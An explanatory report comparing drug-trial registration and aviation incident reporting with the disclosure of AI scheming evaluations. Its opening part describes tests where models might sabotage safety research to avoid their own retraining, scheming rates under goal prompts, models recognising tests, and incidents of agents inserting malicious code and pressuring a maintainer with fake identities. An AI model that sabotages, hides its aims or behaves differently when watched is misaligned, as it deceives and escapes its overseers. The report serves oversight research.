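# What clinical trial registries and aviation safety reporting offer for the disclosure of AI scheming evaluations

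## Why outsiders cannot check a test for scheming

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and publish part of what they find. Some of these tests look for scheming, which means that an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines the term as a combination of covertness (concealing activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight) and misalignment (a gap between the system's goals and what its developers or deployers intend). *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, defines it as "AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals". Scheming requires both concealment and unintended goals, so a model that openly refuses an order is not scheming, and neither is one that keeps a secret because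 its developer told it to.

A scheming evaluation tests whether a model deceives, sabotages or hides its aims when the tester gives it a reason and an opportunity. Outsiders can seldom check the results because the developer owns the model, often designs the test, and decides which results to publish. Medicine and civil aviation faced similar problems decades earlier and set up public registers of drug trials and confidential channels through which pilots report their own mistakes. Whether either would help with AI depends on what outsiders cannot see, which is easiest to learn by following one test from start to finish.

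### One test from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a test for whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team builds each scenario from four settings: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research will alter the model under test, and whether a user is present. In one combination, the model has to write synthetic training data that will make an AI system less inclined to preserve itself. The system to be retrained has the same name as the model under test, and no user is present.

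Because of that shared name, a model that wanted to stay as it is would have a reason to do the work badly. It could do so by writing weak data and submitting it as finished.

None of this is real, because a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this round, simulates the user and makes up the output of every tool the tested model calls. The team ran the exercise in a copy of Claude Code, the coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, since the standard version of the team's testing software often produced fake-looking tools and replies.

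Testers also have to repeat a test, because language models give different output from one run to the next and a single transcript is weak evidence. Souly and colleagues varied the scenarios, and the second model could also roll a conversation back and try another approach, for instance after a refusal. One scenario can therefore yield several branches, and a tester can defensibly score it by the last branch, by whether the behaviour appears in any branch, or by the average over branches. Souly and colleagues keep the three scores separate, but a less careful tester could pick whichever looked best.

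A language model also graded the transcripts, using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in each scenario, and flagged a small share. Human reviewers read some of the flagged transcripts and judged every one they read a false alarm, mostly because the model had a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. The reported result was no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

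UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that a later round, with 297 scenarios and newer Claude models, again found no spontaneous sabotage. A companion test gave each model a work history in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

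If a model sabotaged a fraction p of such tasks, the chance of seeing no case in n independent runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Counting each of the 297 scenarios as one run, that chance is about 5% when p is 1%. So finding no sabotage in this test is compatible with sabotage in roughly one task in a hundred, even if the scenarios resemble real work and the grader misses nothing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests which tempt a model to misbehave can prove misalignment if it does, but can never give robust evidence of alignment if it does not. A reader of a clean result therefore needs to know how thoroughly the testers looked for sabotage.

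Rates above zero need just as much context, because a figure such as "schemed in 30% of cases" means very little without the test's set-up. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) ran five models, all old by late 2026, through 400 scenarios while switching features of the prompt on and off. With no long-term goal, pressure or hints in the prompt, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. An explicit long-term goal, such as staying in service, raised the rate to between 74% and 81% for four of the models, and adding a light hint to the goal raised it to about 99% for two of them. *SchemeArena* also kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed during construction, so these figures do not estimate how often a model schemes in ordinary use.

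Reported figures for the grader can also mislead. Ruan and colleagues checked theirs against human annotators and reported 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision (the share of flagged runs that humans also called scheming) and 100% recall (the share of human-identified scheming that the grader caught). These figures are consistent only if the grader flagged every run in the checked sample, so the check doesn't show whether it can recognize a run without scheming. Readers can work this out because the paper reports all three figures, whereas recall alone would have made the grader look perfect.

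Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, which can change how it behaves and has no close equivalent in a drug trial. In the round that Souly and colleagues describe, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and the Opus 4.5 preview in 17.1%. Their rebuilt environment was fairly hard to tell from real use on ordinary coding tasks, where the best model was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On the sabotage scenarios, the high stakes revealed that the models were being tested. A model's failure to mention a test is also weak evidence that it hasn't recognized one. In each of the six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could separate test prompts from real ones to some degree.

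It is unclear how much results are distorted when a model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues, who saw little change in reasoning models' behaviour when the models said they were in a test. But the paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A reader who saw only that no assessment existed could not have known why.

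### Who runs the tests, and what gets out

Developers run safety tests on their own models and publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers sabotage capability and evaluation awareness. Companies also use models internally before the public has heard of them, a practice that the nonprofit evaluator METR criticised in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). If a company tests such a model and never releases it, there is no system card to report the results.

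The second group is contracted evaluators. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with METR, Apollo Research and others, and that it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what to report. Apollo Research also complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

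Terms for outside evaluators improved in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessors have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access still need its approval to publish.

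Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month pilot that OpenAI agreed to in November. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to attest. thezvi describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcoming the arrangement but arguing that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

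Companies have some good reasons for holding material back. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information that could help malicious actors and commercially sensitive details about computing power and training. Anthropic's remedy is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. This gives the public a second opinion, but readers still cannot check the evidence themselves. When METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it tried to mark where its conclusions rested on evidence that readers could not see.

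Government institutes also depend on developers for access. In its first round of testing, UK AISI could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. GPT-5 never mentioned being in a test, but Souly and colleagues caution that they had less of its reasoning to read.

### Two ways information goes missing

Some information is missing because researchers run studies and do not report them. Suppose a developer runs the same scheming evaluation on six successive versions of a model, with two graders, and publishes the cleanest of the twelve results. Every published figure would be true, but readers would still be misled. Drug companies did something similar with antidepressant trials, publishing the favourable ones and leaving others unpublished, and trial registries developed in response to that kind of selection. A registry is a public database in which each study has an entry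 and an identifier from its start. Preregistration means recording a study's question, method and main outcome, with a date, before anyone knows the results. It exposes outcome switching, where researchers report a different main outcome from the one they named in advance.

Other information goes missing because an incident happens outside any study that could be registered, and the people who saw it don't report it. During routine testing in the summer of 2026, AI agents tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The public knows because UK AISI chose to disclose it, as Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, suing OpenAI in November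 2026, called its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number is a disputed allegation, and ordinary readers have little means of checking it.

Many aviation safety reports describe near misses, events that caused no harm but could easily have done so. Near misses leave no wreckage for an investigator to find, so someone has to report them, often by admitting their own error. Reporter immunity is a promise that people who do so will escape some or all of the penalty. A custodian is a neutral body that holds the reports, or other sealed records, and has no power to punish. NASA is the custodian for American pilots' reports, and it removes details that would reveal who reported or who was involved, which is called de-identification.

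Trial registries and aviation safety reporting do not substitute for each other. A registry works because a study can be recorded when it begins. An unplanned event can only be reported by witnesses, who need protection more than they need a registration form. AI testing can involve both, since some of the worst events happen during evaluations. A developer that kept quiet about such an evaluation would be hiding both a study and an incident.

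### Five questions

The five questions below are this report's own and do not come from a regulator or standards body. They can be asked of any safety finding, whether it comes from a drug trial, a flight crew or an AI company.

1. Does anyone outside know that the test was run? Without a yes here the rest is hard to answer, because nobody looks for a result they have never heard of. For an incident, the equivalent is whether anyone outside knows that it happened.

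2. Was a bad result defined beforehand? Ruan and colleagues fixed a rule: a run counts as scheming only if the grader finds signs of both a misaligned goal and covert behaviour. UK AISI relied on people to overrule its grader. That may well be the better judgement, but it comes after the reviewers have seen the transcripts, and an outsider has to trust it.

3. Were all results reported? This covers every version of the model, every variant of the prompt and every way of counting. "All" has no meaning unless someone holds a list of what the testers ran, so the answer leans on the first question.

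4. Could someone independent have found out anyway? Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a published test, and Ruan and colleagues released their scenarios and code. Researchers can also hunt for real incidents in public sources, as *Scheming in the wild* does. Neither route reaches a model that exists only inside a company.

5. Does silence cost anything? The cost might be a fine, a journal's refusal to publish, or plain embarrassment. Apollo's right to say that OpenAI declined an attestation is a small example: OpenAI can still keep the information to itself, but it can no longer do so unnoticed.

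## The law that made drug trials public

The best-known case of a company withholding drug trial results involves paroxetine, an antidepressant that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, tested the drug in Study 329, a trial of adolescents with major depression that ran from 1994 to 1998 at 12 academic psychiatry centres in North America.

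### Study 329 and the unpublished trials

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) describes the design from the company's original protocol, the document that sets out a trial's methods. The trial randomly assigned 275 patients to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. The protocol named two main outcomes, the average fall in score on the Hamilton depression scale, a standard measure of symptoms, and the share of patients who responded. A response meant a score of 8 or less, or a fall of at least half.

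In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*. They concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for patients aged 12 to 18.

When Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found no significant benefit on any outcome named in the protocol. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Differences at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five if neither drug worked (P = 0.20). They also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on paroxetine.

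The reanalysts were not neutral. One had served as an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse documents for a class action over Study 329. Their finding on harms also depended on their judgement, because they reclassified some events, for example from "mood lability" to "suicidality". They did this using the original case report forms, on which clinic staff record each patient's data. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, they had these forms for only 34% of participants. The finding on effectiveness requires less trust in them, because GSK had chosen the outcomes before anyone knew the results. GSK also approved the reanalysts' plan before they began.

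*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft of the 2001 article, with limited input from the named authors, and that SmithKline Beecham sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine. The named authors deny that it was ghostwritten.

Study 329 had been published, but some of GSK's other Paxil studies had not. In October 2003 the office of New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked GSK for all its Paxil studies, and Spitzer sued in June 2004. *GlaxoSmithKline faces US lawsuit over concealment of trial results* (Dyer, 2004) quotes the charge of "repeated and persistent fraud" and describes the suit as a first for a US public authority. According to Fox News' *NY Attorney General Sues Glaxo on Paxil Marketing*, the suit alleged that GSK had run at least five studies of Paxil in children and adolescents and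 published only one, which had mixed results. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that Spitzer's office cited company documents about a decision to release only the more positive studies. GSK replied that it had acted responsibly and made all its paediatric studies available.

The two sides settled that August, so no court ruled on those claims. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*, GSK paid New York $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of all its studies since December 2000 in a registry on its website. It continued to call the charges unfounded.

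The settlement payment was trivial for a company of GSK's size, but the disclosure proved useful. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree et al., 2014) could draw on every trial of paroxetine that GSK had sponsored, published or not. Earlier analyses had covered only the trials that companies submitted for a drug's first approval. But the settlement bound only GSK, which ran the registry itself.

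Correcting the 2001 article has taken far longer. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, some of them about its promotion of Paxil for adolescents and its part in the article. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal first attached a warning to the article on 30 September 2025, about three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher. By then other researchers had cited the article 451 times. A judge dismissed the suit in 2026 because, according to Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*, the lawyer lacked legal standing. The lawyer has since sued again, this time seeking a corrective notice.

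### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatry researcher in Oregon, and his colleagues studied how common the practice was across a whole class of drugs, rather than at one company. They used the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale. A company seeking approval has to tell the agency about its trials, including the failures, so the files contain a list that the company cannot remove trials from afterwards. Turner's team took all the trials on file for 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004, searched for a matching publication for each, and asked the sponsors about any they could not find. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports a total of 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

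The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat placebo by a statistically significant margin, and companies published 37 of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published as the FDA saw them, according to *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome*. A doctor reading the journals would therefore have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive, whereas the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

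These counts also separate the effect of missing trials from that of misreported ones. If companies had published every trial but presented those 11 as successes, 49 of 74 trials (66%) would have looked positive. If they had left the same trials unpublished but reported the rest as the FDA saw them, the share would have been 37 of 51 (73%). Neither change alone would have made the published literature match the FDA's files. A public list of trials reveals which studies are missing, but catching misreported ones also requires a record of what each trial set out to measure.

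Selective publication also made the drugs look stronger. Turner's team measured each drug's effect as the gap between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores, so that trials using different scales could be compared. The published effect was 32% larger than the effect in the FDA's data, a figure also given in *From case-control averages to validated subgroups*. The distortion varied by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found that the effect was 10% smaller in the FDA data than in the published data for fluoxetine and 41% smaller for nefazodone, which means that nefazodone's published effect was about 1.7 times its effect in the FDA data. Every fluoxetine trial had been published, whereas results were missing for 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials.

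Turner's comparison probably understates how much was hidden, because it covered only trials that companies had reported to a regulator. Trials that a company ran after approval, or for a use it never sought approval for, might not have been included.

### The journal editors' rule

Medical journals made the first general rule. On 8 September 2004, less than two weeks after GSK settled, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The members included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*. The rule applied to trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005, and sponsors of trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register them.

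The editors gave a broader reason for the rule than the Paxil suit, though the timing might suggest that the suit prompted it. *Clinical Trial Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004) begins with the people who volunteer for trials. They trust that taking part will help others, and a company that hides the result breaks that trust.

The rule worked because sponsors had to decide whether to register a trial before its first patient enrolled, when nobody knew how it would turn out. A company that wanted to be able to publish good results in a leading journal therefore had to register every trial that might produce them, including those that would later fail. By the time a bad result arrived, the trial was already on the public register, and anyone could ask what became of it.

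*Update on Trials Registration*, a follow-up statement by De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), applied the registration requirement to trials that assigned people in advance to a treatment group and a comparison group to study an effect on health. Phase 1 trials, the early studies that look for major toxicity or measure how the body processes a drug, were exempt. Phase 3 trials, which aim to change medical practice, had to be registered. For two years, each editor would decide case by case on trials in between, such as those that explore the biology of a disease, because the committee worried that compulsory registration might slow innovation.

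To register a trial, the sponsor filled in 20 fields drawn up at a World Health Organization meeting, none of which covered results. The fields included a unique number, the registration date, the funders, the condition, the treatment and its duration, who could take part, the planned number of participants, and whether an ethics committee had approved the study. The sponsor also had to give the main outcome and when it would be measured, for example blood pressure at 12 months.

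The committee would accept only nonprofit registries that were free for anyone to search, were open to all registrants, and had some way to check that entries were valid. GSK's own website would not have qualified. BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004) reported that the drug industry's trade association would launch a database that October, but it was unclear whether the database would meet all these conditions.

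Some drug companies were already registering trials without naming the drug. A search of ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, on 4 May 2005 found entries that gave the name of the treatment as "investigational drug", although a narrower US law already required the actual name. De Angelis and colleagues responded that they would treat a registration with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate, and that each editor would read the fields before considering an article.

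The editors had no power over a sponsor that expected to keep a drug's trials private or was content to publish elsewhere. A sponsor that registered could still leave the results unpublished.

### What US law requires

Congress closed part of that gap with section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which took effect on 27 September 2007. It made registration on ClinicalTrials.gov a legal duty for most trials of drugs and medical devices, and added a duty to report results. The Department of Health and Human Services published the detailed regulation, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), nine years later, on 21 September 2016. The regulation took effect on 18 January 2017, and sponsors had to comply by 18 April 2017, according to *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*, a page on ClinicalTrials.gov.

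The version in force in June 2026, in eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission*, covers a drug trial that meets four conditions:

- Researchers assign participants to a treatment according to a protocol.
- The trial is not phase 1.
- The FDA regulates the drug.
- The trial has a link to the United States: a site there, a drug made there and exported for the study, or an investigational new drug application, which is the filing a company makes with the FDA to test a drug on people.

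Similar conditions apply to devices, except that small feasibility studies are exempt. Each trial has one "responsible party" that must comply, usually the sponsor. The sponsor can pass this role to the lead researcher only if that researcher controls the data and has the right to publish the results.

The responsible party must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The journals' rule is stricter, so a company that registers on day 20 obeys the law but may be unable to publish in a member journal. The form has 41 items, some of which apply only to devices. They cover the trial's purpose and design, the drug's current and former names, the sites, the planned enrolment, who can take part and, if the trial stops early, why. The former names let readers connect a drug tested under a code number with the brand name it is later sold under. Every main outcome needs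 a name, the measure used and the time at which researchers will assess it.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs the registry, must post a drug trial's entry within 30 days. It gives each entry a unique NCT number. The responsible party must update most items at least once a year and report a change in recruitment status within 30 days. Earlier versions stay public, so if a sponsor changes a trial's main outcome, readers can still see the original.

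Results are normally due one year after the primary completion date, the day on which researchers examine or treat the last participant for the main outcome. The deadline applies even if the sponsor stopped the trial early. The responsible party must submit:

- how many people started and finished in each group;
- results for every main and secondary outcome, with the planned statistical tests;
- tables of deaths, all serious adverse events, and other adverse events that affected more than 5% of any group;
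- the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, from which it may remove trade secrets and personal details;
- whether any agreement restricts an outside lead researcher from discussing or publishing the results.

Some circumstances change the deadline:

| Situation | When results are due |
|---|---|
| Ordinary trial | 1 year after the primary completion date |
| Product not yet approved for any use, and the sponsor certifies that it intends to continue development | 30 days after approval, or after an application has stayed withdrawn for 210 days; in any case within 2 years of the certification |
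| Approved product, and the manufacturer certifies that it is seeking approval for a new use | 30 days after the FDA approves the use, ends its review without approval, or the application has stayed withdrawn for 210 days; in any case within 2 years of the certification |
| NIH accepts a request for more time | The date that NIH sets; a sponsor may ask more than once |
| The department grants a waiver for extraordinary circumstances | Never, for the items waived; the public entry notes the waiver and the department must explain it to Congress |

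The two certified delays address the concern that publishing results while a product is awaiting approval could help competitors. Sponsors must certify before the one-year deadline, so results can arrive up to three years after the primary completion date, or later if NIH grants an extension. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new use must also certify every trial of the product for that use that belongs in the application, so it cannot report the good trials on time and delay the bad ones.

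If these rules had existed in the 1990s, they would have exposed the trouble with Study 329 before the article appeared. The trial ended in February 1998 at the latest. Even with the longest certified delay, GSK would have had to post the results by February 2001, along with the protocol naming the main outcomes. The article came out that July, so readers could have compared it with the posted results and protocol.

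The 2016 regulation also requires results for trials of products that the FDA has not approved, if the primary completion date is on or after 18 January 2017. For earlier trials, the duty to report results ordinarily applied only to approved products, so a company could find that a drug did harm, abandon it and keep the results private. Another company would want those results before testing a similar drug on people.

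Sponsors of new medical devices can keep their trials secret for longer. NIH withholds a trial's registration entry until the FDA clears or approves the device, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier release. The public may therefore not learn of the trial until its results are due.

Failing to register, failing to report results and submitting false information are all prohibited under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Offenders can face civil or criminal proceedings and fines, the amounts of which are set in the Act rather than the regulation. If the department funds a trial and the grant recipient has not reported, the department must give it 30 days to comply before withholding the remaining grant money and any future grant. That is a serious threat to a university but hardly matters to a large drug company, which depends far less on public grants. The law's effect on such companies therefore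 depends on the regulator's willingness to prosecute or fine them.

Europe moved more slowly. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Editors reiterate trial registration call* (May 2005) reported that companies there did not generally have to disclose a trial's results, or even that the trial had taken place. The European Union adopted its Clinical Trials Regulation in 2014, and it has applied since 31 January 2022. Unlike the American law, it makes registration part of applying for permission to run a drug trial. Sponsors apply through a single online system that feeds the public register, so they can't lawfully start a trial without registering it. The regulation also covers phase 1 trials, although sponsors can defer publishing some details. It requires a summary of results within a year of the trial's end, with a version for lay readers. Member states set the penalties.

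### Why a drug trial is hard to hide

Registration rules are easier to enforce when people outside the company can notice that an entry is missing. A drug trial involves many such people. In Study 329, an ethics board had to approve the protocol and consent form before each centre began, and every patient had to agree in writing. Staff at 12 centres recorded each patient's data on case report forms. The evidence could survive even if none of these people suspected wrongdoing, because hospitals keep files for their own reasons and patients remember having been in a trial.

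The FDA holds the most useful records on drug trials. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* describes a request to the agency, under the US Freedom of Information Act, for its files on six widely prescribed antidepressants. The FDA sent copies of its medical and statistical reviews. Because companies must submit information on all their trials when they apply for approval, the researchers had reason to think their list of trials was complete up to that point.

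The FDA's disclosure still left out the average change in patients' scores for nine trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit. GSK's online register had data for four of them. The FDA files also stop at approval, so later trials were missing. Records elsewhere can be even less complete. Le Noury and colleagues, for example, could find no further information about which ethics board had approved Study 329.

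These records prove that a trial took place, but they are scattered among hospitals, committees and government offices, and few people know which questions to ask. Spitzer got the unpublished Paxil studies by requesting all of them under a state's legal authority, and Turner needed a regulator's archive. A registry gives everyone a single place to look. The independent records make it risky to leave a trial out of the registry, because a nurse, a patient or an FDA reviewer could later reveal it.

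An AI developer can test a model for scheming without recruiting patients, getting approval from an ethics board or opening a hospital site. If AI companies had to register these tests, far fewer outsiders could notice a missing entry than with drug trials.

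## What trial registration changed and what it did not

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, five years before the journal editors' rule took effect. Around 2000, large trials of heart disease treatments began to report far fewer successes, and registration is one possible reason.

### Fewer successes in heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) studied trials funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) between 1970 and 2012. It included randomised trials that tested a drug or dietary supplement in adults, cost more than $500,000 a year, and aimed to reduce cardiovascular risk, disease or death. Of the 55 that qualified, 30 published their main results before 2000 and 25 in 2000 or later.

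Kaplan and Irvin recalculated the treatment's effect on the main outcome the same way for every trial, and counted a trial as a success only if the benefit was statistically significant. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 succeeded (57%), compared with 2 of the 25 later ones (8%). If the true success rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 2,000 times. Researchers had registered all 25 later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing, and none of the earlier 30.

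Registration could lower the success rate because a trial measures many outcomes, and researchers who are free to pick the main one afterwards can choose one that showed a benefit. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If their researchers had not named a main outcome in advance, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier rate.

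Kaplan and Irvin also looked for other causes. Comparing treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos would have made positive results harder to get in later trials, but the share using a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%. Companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely explanation, since researchers had published 97% of trials of this size in an earlier NHLBI count.

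Two other explanations for the fall remain possible. Routine heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot show that registration caused the fall.

The main difficulty is that researchers registered every trial in the later group and none in the earlier one, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Registration also came late for 18 of the 25 later trials, which received their first funding before the registry opened. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry predated publication, a looser test than the journal editors' later rule.

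Very large trials often find no significant benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 such trials (28%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. That rate lies between the two NHLBI figures, so the later heart trials may have both happened to test less effective treatments and had less freedom in how they reported their results.

### Antidepressants approved since 2008

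Turner's group had an advantage over Kaplan and Irvin because the FDA's files recorded what each trial had found before anyone wrote it up for a journal. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the group's 2008 comparison on four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. A trial counted as transparently reported if a journal article agreed with the FDA's verdict on it.

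| | 12 older drugs (74 trials) | 4 newer drugs (30 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| All trials reported transparently | 54% | 73% |
| Negative trials reported transparently | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect according to journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Effect according to the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The counts for the older drugs differ by one from those in the 2008 study. Effects are again measured against the spread of patients' scores. Journals exaggerated the older drugs' effect by 0.10 and the newer drugs' effect by 0.05, and the exaggeration disappeared when Turner's group counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved. The group found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013.

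Companies still left six negative trials unpublished, five of them for one drug, vilazodone. The paper's list gives a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials. Companies published all 22 of these, but only two of the other eight. They reported 6 of the 8 negative trials with a number as negative, in agreement with the FDA, but only 1 of the 7 without. Turner and colleagues did not test this pattern, and the trials without a number may be older, from a time when fewer companies registered trials or published negative results. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if public registration makes it harder to hide a trial's results.

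Registration did not stop companies from presenting trials favourably. One article combined two negative trials of desvenlafaxine, both registered, and reported a positive overall result. It handled patients who dropped out differently from the main planned analysis. When Turner's group pooled the two trials using the results in the FDA's files, the benefit was not significant (P = 0.27). The article did report the separate negative results, but not until the fifth page of the results section.

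Turner and colleagues think that the new rules played a major role in the improvement, but acknowledge that it might have happened without them. Antidepressant makers had faced lawsuits and years of critical studies, so they had reason to be careful. The newer trials were also about three times as large, with a median of roughly 440 patients compared with 148, and a larger trial is probably harder to leave unpublished. The comparison includes only 15 negative trials from a handful of companies, which is too few to separate these influences.

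### Main outcomes that changed on the way to print

If the registry holds a trial's original plan, readers can compare it with the published article. A team at Oxford did this for every trial published during six weeks of late 2015 in five leading journals (the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*). *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes what the team found and how the journals reacted.

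All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline for reporting trials. CONSORT lets researchers change an outcome after a trial has started if the article reports the change and explains it. The team looked for a protocol dated before each trial began and, if there was none, used the registry entry from that time. Only 29 of the 67 trials had such a protocol publicly available, so for most trials the registry was the only place to check.

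The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials (87%). Many concerned secondary outcomes, so the problem is less serious than that figure suggests. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the 97 main outcomes they had named in advance, but 13 of the 67 trials left out at least one altogether. They reported only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new. The team did not judge whether any discrepancy changed a trial's conclusion.

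A 2015 review cited by the COMPare team found similar problems. Across 27 earlier studies, a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a main outcome. Eight of those studies also checked whether the switches helped researchers report a significant result, and in half of the trials they did.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* printed 16 of the 20 it received, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals* published all seven of theirs online. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs, although both had helped to make registration compulsory in 2004.

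Some of the editors' reasons are good. Editors at *Annals* argued that registry entries are often vague or out of date and that researchers sometimes have to correct a poor plan. Planning outcomes in advance, they wrote, is "not an altar at which to worship". For one *Annals* trial, the team itself found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period. *JAMA* said that inaccurate registry entries were more the responsibility of the people who ran the registries. But even when there is a good reason to change an outcome, the change should be disclosed.

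The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the article, the registry and the protocol. This comparison took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. Few doctors will spend that long checking one article, and if editors don't check either, the registered outcome doesn't constrain anyone. The team made its own work easier to check by posting its coding sheets online, and feedback revealed two errors among 756 discrepancies.

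### Results that arrived late or never

The duty to post results is easier to police, because a missing result needs no interpretation. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *The Lancet*, 2020) identified the trials that were required to have reported results under the 2016 regulation as of 16 September 2019. The registry held 316,342 trials. About 93% fell outside the legal duty, and most of the rest were not yet due. Excluding another 666 whose sponsors had permission to delay left 4,209 trials with results due.

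Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 trials, or 40.9% of those due. Counting late results raised the share to 63.8%, and the remaining 1,523 trials had no posted results. The on-time share had stopped improving in July 2018.

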